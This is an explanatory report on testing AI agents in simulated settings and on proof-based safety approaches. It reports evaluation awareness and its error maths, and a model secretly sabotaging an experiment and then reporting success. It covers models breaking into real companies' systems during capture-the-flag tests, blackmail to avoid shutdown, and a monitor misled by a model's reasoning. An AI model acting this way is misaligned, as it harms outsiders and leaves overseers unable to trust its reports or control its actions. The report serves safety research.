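Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven, so even 200 million miles of average human driving would include only two or three deaths. Crash rates also don't distinguish crashes caused by a misread scene from those caused by a worn tyre or another driver's mistake, and they leave out errors that don't cause a collision, such as illegally passing a school bus or blocking a junction during a power cut.

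## Do tests in simulated worlds show how an AI will act in the real one?

Crash rates and case reports become available only after a system has had the chance to do harm. Developers test language-model agents in invented companies, networks and conversations to find out earlier how they behave. If an agent helps an invented founder hide a payment from investors, nobody loses money, and testers can repeat the same situation with other models.

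A robot may do worse outside its simulator because the physics is different. Language models add another problem because they can detect signs that a setting is artificial and change their behaviour.

### Building an invented workplace

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, audited models from six companies in simulated scenarios. They wrote scenarios that gave the agent a job, instructions and a history. A second language model, the *auditor*, ran each scenario using Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic. The auditor played the agent's colleagues and supplied the files and messages that the agent's tools returned. A third model then read the transcript and classified it, for example as "covert sabotage" or "compliant".

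In one scenario, the agent works for an AI research team and has objected to an experiment that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, but the project lead has overruled the objection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment ran without changing anything, and then reported success. It disclosed the change only when the lead asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once.

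These numbers don't reliably rank the models. A model that never sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%. The researchers also refined the scenario by testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led other models to do the same.

### Can a model recognise a test?

Whether a setting is real is part of its state, because deleting a customer's records does harm only if the customer exists. The agent has to infer this from clues, such as whether the emails look like ones people would write.

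In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92%.

Other experiments that year found that a model's belief about whether it is being tested affects its behaviour. In a scenario where an agent could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Bronson Schoen and colleagues addressed this problem by altering references to being tested in models' written reasoning, and found that awareness of a test did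 reduce covert rule-breaking.

The evidence from newer models is less clear. According to the news site Upstox, Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally became more compliant when it suspected scrutiny. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also recognise a test without writing that it has.

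The resulting error in a test can be large. If p is the share of runs in which the model treats the setting as unreal, then

rate of harm = p × h_unreal + (1 − p) × h_real

where h_unreal and h_real are the rates of harm when the model treats the setting as unreal and as real. Suppose that Opus 4's figures of 6.5% and 55% reflect cause and effect, and that a model suspects a test in 80% of test runs but in only 5% of real situations. The test would then show harm in 16% of runs, while the true rate in use would be 53%. If a model behaves worse when it treats the setting as unreal, the test errs in the other direction and makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

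### Four break-ins during a simulation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reported three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

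All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented target and retrieve hidden data. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but didn't limit where it could look for the data. The machines did have a live internet connection, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that the models had not "escaped". The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal when testing what a model can do.

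| Model | Runs | What it did | How it read the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the invented target, and took user data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained almost every sign of the real internet as part of the simulation |
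| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | Concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outsider's system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Treated the system as part of the exercise, without calling it simulated |

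The false statement about internet access can explain why a model first believed it was offline, but it can't so easily explain why the error lasted. Suppose a model begins 99% sure that it is offline, and each new clue is independent and ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By the belief calculation, the probability that the internet is real rises from 1% to 9% after one clue, 50% after two and 91% after three. The seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

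The calculation fails if the model assumes that a good enough simulation would produce the same clues as the real world, because then no clue counts as evidence. Mythos 5 reasoned much like this when it found many real websites and wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". It also took the date on the systems, 2026, as a sign that they were staged. Its idea of the current year seems to have been outdated, because a model's training data ends some time before people use it.

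### From "believed" to "biased reasoning"

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the systems were part of the exercise. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and recklessness. By September, the company was calling motivated reasoning "biased reasoning", and it regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

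For part of the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model's tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as real for only 1% of its actions, treated them as simulated for 72%, and didn't address the question for the rest. The internal research model showed a smaller gap, of 66% against 31%, while it was examining whether the internet was real.

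The comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The copies hadn't seen the prompt that ruled out internet access, and even a careful reader who had seen it would have doubted the first few clues. The copies also had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it.

Mythos 5's answers to questions inserted into the record of the run are harder to explain in this way. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later, after it had seen much more of the real internet, the figure was about 15%. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was presented as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of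 cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of being dishonest. Tools that translate a network's internal numbers into text suggested unspoken doubts at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had referred to a simulation. The text these tools produce can be made up, and Anthropic treats it as weak evidence.

### Editing the record

The researchers also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. Just before Mythos 5 committed itself to the package, they added realistic details, such as genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its actions hardly changed, and it went outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without these details. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet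 stopped it from publishing the package there, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

A record showing that the target was an established business did not change Opus 4.7's behaviour, because the model already treated the company as real. But a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was only reading. An instruction from the operator reduced that share to zero.

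The two models seem to need different fixes. Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what it was permitted to do, and correcting that mistake largely corrected its behaviour. Better evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, which suggests that its training had given too little weight to possible harm to outsiders. A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if three of the model's turns came in between.

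The replays also make it less reassuring that the newest of the three models stopped by itself, as the July account noted. When the researchers reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely linked, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have continued indefinitely.

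Letting the model stop worked better. In another replay, the instructions let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it always did so within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that every task can be solved, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone connects the test system to the internet by mistake, which would make the claim false.

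### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

A handful of runs can't show how often models behave like this, so Anthropic built new scenarios with its auditing tool. The first was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, the agent could finish a coding task only by probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. The third copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face.

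| Scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag: severe harm | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Coding tasks: tried to cross the boundary | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on an imitation of Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all these tests, but its own figure for the older Sonnet 4.6 on the coding tasks is 70%. The attack in the last row can be reproduced despite the zeros there, because a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit its scoring carried it out in 38% of runs.

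The rates are hard to interpret because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often agents face impossible tasks with unclear limits in ordinary work. Anthropic's main caveat is that the replication is a simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model had written, correctly, that the setting was fake in some way.

Suppose a model does severe harm in 40% of the cases where it treats the setting as unreal, and never otherwise. If it treats 80% of test runs as unreal but only 5% of real situations, it will do severe harm in 32% of test runs and 2% of real situations. The replication would then greatly overstate the real risk. But the July incidents happened on the real internet, and there Mythos 5 wrote for hours that it was in a simulation. The 5% figure could be much too low for an agent whose instructions wrongly describe its setting.

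Training may contribute to this mistake. Models practise largely in imitation websites and programs, where concluding that nothing is real is usually correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, it used that conclusion to justify reckless or dishonest actions, such as paying with a colleague's card. The rate fell as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded the habit overall. Anthropic could not find a single cause, but a version of the model trained on more tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle reasoned with less bias, averaging 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The company had left such tasks out of the final version partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake.

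### A monitor persuaded by the model

Biased reasoning can also mislead the programs that check an agent's work. Anthropic ran the transcripts through one of its monitors, a language model that reads records of agents' actions afterwards and flags dangerous actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

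Removing the reasoning doesn't work in every case. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had done, and without the reasoning the monitor flagged nothing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, catch these behaviours reliably.

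### Outside evidence and live websites

Nearly all the detailed evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on language models to classify the transcripts. Outsiders can check part of the analysis because Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run. The evaluation group METR has an agreement giving it wide access to transcripts and staff, but doesn't appear to have published findings on the incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three METR researchers, assesses a different document and is based only on that document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing.

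Some independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with several models in July. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so this behaviour doesn't require an accidental connection. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. It leaves open how far the model recognised that the people were real. The same day, a second testing organisation reported further cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers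 find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Less dramatic tasks have also had real effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and their impact minimal.

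*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects the owners of real websites, but testers now have to simulate the web, and a model that treats the simulated sites as unreal will be correct.

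## Can checking a plan inside a model show that it is safe?

A proof can cover every situation that a model allows, while a test shows only what a system did in the situations somebody tried. A proof also holds whether or not the system detects that it is being tested. For example, the "add" function in Redwood's benchmark that returned 2x passed its tests, but nobody could prove that it adds every pair of numbers correctly, because it returns 2 for 1 + 2.

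That proof covers only the function's output. With a greenhouse computer, people care about what the outputs do to the crop, so a proof of safety also needs a description of how the greenhouse responds.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems whose safety rests on proofs of this kind. Such a system needs:

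- a **world model** in mathematical form, which also describes how uncertain its predictions are;
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects, such as "the chance of the greenhouse passing 38 °C this week is below one in a million";
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

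The world model lets the verifier check the consequences of the computer's commands as well as the commands themselves. Engineers would have to go back to testing examples if they had no verifier.

They argue mainly that testing can't provide the assurance that dangerous systems need. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI tested for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4%.

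A proof can be very hard to find, but a few hundred lines of code can check it. People could therefore let a powerful AI system search for the proof without trusting that system.

A system can also satisfy a safety specification completely, unlike a typical reward. Once a computer keeps the greenhouse below 38 °C, further cooling doesn't satisfy the specification any better, so the computer is less likely to drive neglected variables to extremes. The specification still doesn't protect a variable it leaves out.

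Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret, such as the one in Dreamer, ranks just above having no explicit model. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models derived from the laws of physics rank higher still.

### What a guarantee is worth

Suppose the verifier proves that a plan causes harm with probability at most ε in the model. As in the simulation lemma, let δ be the model's largest error at any step, measured in *total variation*, the share of probability assigned to the wrong outcomes. A simulated run and a real run can then be paired so that they match for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is never less than 1 − Tδ.

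While they stay together, harm happens in the world only if it happens in the model. If they separate, the cautious assumption is that harm follows. The true probability of harm is therefore at most

ε + Tδ

With ε = 0.000001, δ = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the limit is about 0.1, so a plan with a one-in-a-million risk in the model could have a one-in-ten risk in the world. Nearly all of that comes from model error, so even a proof that the plan has no risk in the model (ε = 0) would leave the limit at about 0.1. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula, in which a plan proved safe in the model stays safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ, or about 90.5% here.

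Most wrong predictions do no harm, so the real risk may be far below the limit, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a risk as high as the limit. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require a δ of about one in 10 million. The same build-up of small errors also reduces how far ahead a model can safely be used to choose between policies.

The calculation also assumes that the model starts in the right state. If its probabilities for the starting state are off by δ₀, the limit becomes ε + δ₀ + Tδ. If the model gives almost no probability to the truth about one important fact at the start, δ₀ is close to 1 and the guarantee is useless, however well the model predicts each step.

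Measuring such a small δ is slow. If the model predicts with certainty what one action does in one state, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a wrong prediction to be 95% confident that the error for that action in that state is below 0.0001. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* argues that systems should learn models together with a measured error, so that the 2026 paper's "verifiable" models would at least come with a known δ. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, and the scoring and execution of plans.

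### Predicting what a command will do

A computer terminal should be an easy place to check plans, since people wrote all its rules. One proposal is for an agent to use a text world model to predict a command's result, and to run the command only if that result looks harmless. This check relies on the model just as a proof would.

In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested how far such predictions can be trusted. They built a benchmark of 700 short scripts, 100 in each of seven categories that they expected to be hard to predict. Two models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, had to predict each script's exact output and its exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded. The team then ran the scripts in a container, with a 30-second limit, and compared the results with the predictions.

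| What makes the script hard to predict | Qwen: exit code correct | Qwen: output correct | Meta: output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that resembles a familiar program but differs | 100% | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions to the model hidden in the script | 100% | 96% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | 72% | 48% | 31% |
| Randomness and timing | 94% | 31% | 9% |
| Details of software versions | 95% | 41% | 9% |
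| Dependence on the network, devices or the time | 87% | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 16% |
| All scripts | 91% | 48% | 23% |

Qwen's output was wrong for 95% of the scripts that depended on the outside environment. This figure doesn't estimate the error rate on everyday commands, because the team chose difficult scripts and counted an output as wrong if even one character differed. A wrong timestamp, for instance, counted as an error, though it is usually harmless.

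The exit-code results are less reassuring than they look. Of the 700 scripts, 612 finished normally, so always predicting success would have been right 87% of the time. Qwen was right 91% of the time and Meta's model 77%. On the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen predicted the right exit code for 49% and Meta's model for 1%. An approval check is meant to catch commands that go wrong, and the models too often predicted success for those commands.

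### Why the predictions fail

Even a much better model would still have some of these failures. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish. A model that could predict every program's running time could do this, so no such model can exist. The two tested models were also far from that limit. When the team let scripts run for up to an hour and asked for estimates of their running times, both models underestimated in 95% of cases. Meta's model predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts, but 21% were still running after an hour.

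Turing's proof doesn't rule out a cautious check. A verifier can reject any program whose running time it can't establish, or the computer can stop any program still running after 30 seconds. These methods will sometimes reject or interrupt useful work, and Imgrund and colleagues warn that a program stopped partway through can leave a system in an unexpected state.

These models handle randomness badly because they predict one result where several are possible. In one script, three processes each wrote a letter at the same moment. Qwen predicted the letters in the order they had in the script, but the computer produced another order. A model that listed all six possible orders would have been correct, and a verifier could have checked each one, but ten processes would have more than three million orders.

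The remaining cause is that the models lacked information about the particular machine. Both correctly interpreted an option introduced in a recent version of a common program, but the test machine had an older version and returned an error. Both also predicted that a network connection was active when the machine had no such connection.

Imgrund and colleagues give an example of how this could do damage, though they don't report it as a real incident. A script is meant to delete temporary files from a project's folder, which it finds through an environment variable, a named value stored on the computer. The world model's starting state includes this variable because it exists on the automated build service where such scripts often run. On the agent's own machine the variable is missing, so the script deletes essential system programs instead. The model could have predicted the effect of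 the deletion perfectly from its starting state. Its error is in the starting state itself, which is the δ₀ of the guarantee.

An imperfect check is even weaker if a planner keeps proposing plans until one passes. Suppose a check approves 90% of safe plans and only 1% of dangerous ones. If a planner proposes 100 safe plans and 9,900 dangerous ones, the check approves 90 safe plans and 99 dangerous ones, so more than half of the approved plans are dangerous.

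Imgrund and colleagues tested predictions rather than a working approval system, and knew of no publicly available agent that relies on such a system. The results weren't all bad, since Qwen largely ignored instructions hidden in the scripts, which language models commonly follow.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

If a terminal is this hard to predict, a hospital or a city should be much harder. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to a symbolic model, not to the physical world, and that the threats people most want to exclude involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

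They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works only for uncertainty that the model can represent. The proof can account for pests if the model gives them a probability of 20%, but it can't account for whitefly if the model has no variable for them.

They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a proof of safety has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker has to predict only one that works. Uber's test car and Cruise's taxi also did serious damage without any complicated plan, because they predicted badly.

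They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That helps anyone who has to audit a system, but some methods still need stronger assumptions than others. A million miles of driving on real roads will include potholes, drunk drivers and other things that nobody thought to list, whereas a proof covers only what is in the model. The road test can become outdated, though, because people may later start to drive more aggressively around driverless cars.

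### Where verification works

Proving a narrower claim can require modelling less of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens. The proof would need a model of the machine but not of the human body. However, it would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list of pathogens it covers.

The clearest success so far is in software. An operating system's *kernel* is the central program that controls memory and decides what other programs may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the code of a small kernel called seL4, about 8,700 lines long, does what its specification requires. The US defence research agency DARPA later used verified components, including seL4, in a programme called HACMS. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that these components withstood sustained attacks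 by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew.

A kernel suits formal verification because it runs on a processor with written rules, and engineers can define what the kernel should do in every case. However, the proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and Ammann notes that the effort has grown steeply with the size of the system. The proof also doesn't show that the helicopter will fly well. Even for software, the model can omit something important, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

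### Cautious models, monitors and fallbacks

Outside software, engineers can use a *conservative* model, which gives a range of possible outcomes instead of a single precise prediction. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for all of them. Suppose the greenhouse is at 20 °C, the crop suffers below 10 °C, and open vents cool the air by about 2 °C an hour. On that estimate, the vents could stay open for five hours. If the model allows for any rate between 1 and 4 °C an hour, the verifier will approve only two and a half hours.

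As long as the true rate always falls within the range, the term Tδ disappears from the guarantee and only ε remains. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way too, with a set of possible behaviours instead of one forecast. Choosing the range is difficult. If a car had to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians did, it might never be able to move.

A *runtime monitor* checks whether the world still matches the model while the system runs. If the greenhouse cools by 6 °C in an hour, perhaps because a storm has broken a pane, the range is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. The monitor can then close the vents and hand control to a simpler program. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues describe backup systems that rely on fewer assumptions about the road and need to meet only a smaller set of essential safety rules. Ammann proposes certifying the main controller,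 monitor and backup controller together.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the steps at which the model fails to match the world, and the fallback then always prevents harm. The model's contribution to the earlier limit falls from 0.1 to 0.001. But the missed 1% is unlikely to be a random sample. A monitor compares predictions with sensor readings, so it will tend to miss errors in variables that no sensor measures. It will also tend to miss errors hidden by faulty sensors. For example, a pest alarm that has stopped working will match a prediction of no pests.

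The fallback must also be safe in the situation that triggers it. At the Trane sites, returning control to the old controller was safe because that controller had run the buildings for years. Pulling over was also meant to be safe, but it wasn't when a woman was underneath Cruise's taxi. Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for human confirmation.

For computer commands, Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the world model details of the actual machine, and looking up the time or the state of the network instead of having the model predict them. The real run should then use the same values as the prediction. They also suggest making several predictions to expose randomness, and limiting every program's time and memory. Their general rule is to treat the world model as an untrusted component. In the example with the missing variable, checking that the variable existed would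 have prevented the deletion.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, led it at the start. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. This was meant to build support for releasing powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

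In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a planned project to train specialised AI systems because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof instead. The agency then dropped its second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who has taken over as director, says international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely.

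Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Verifying a firewall is much closer to verifying seL4 than to modelling a society, so the goal is more realistic, but success would show less about controlling powerful AI in general.

The published results are still preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theory teams, some active and some finished. None of these accounts describes an AI system that operates in the physical world under a proved guarantee. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

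### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another of the proposal's authors, is working on the world model. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop *Scientist AI*, a system that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a formal argument for its safety.

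The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor explains what people write instead of imitating it. Training would reward the predictor for fitting a fixed dataset and never for the effects of its answers. Separate code would take any actions, and a guardrail would use the predictor to estimate the harm from each one.

The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. Suppose acting would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%. The difference in log-odds is

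ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) − ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.70

If the threshold is 0.5, the guardrail blocks the action, and the system can switch to a safe fallback.

The main theorem gives conditions under which training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor would let serious harm past the guardrail only if it underestimated risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in the training favours them. The result depends heavily on that rarity, which they have not measured in a working system. They also state the requirements for tagging the training data but do not yet have an algorithm that meets them.

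The theorem addresses hidden goals. It measures harm by what a careful reasoner could expect from the available data, so it does not cover honest mistakes made from ignorance, and the problem of the term Tδ remains. If the data contain nothing about whitefly, a perfectly honest predictor may still approve a plan that lets them spread. *AI and World Models* (2026) likewise observes that any proof of safety depends on a world model, whether an AI system uses that model for science or engineering.

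LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal case based on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The one experiment described in LawZero's *Research* tested whether ordinary language models could detect changes to their internal numbers. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to judge whether other AI systems' actions are safe.
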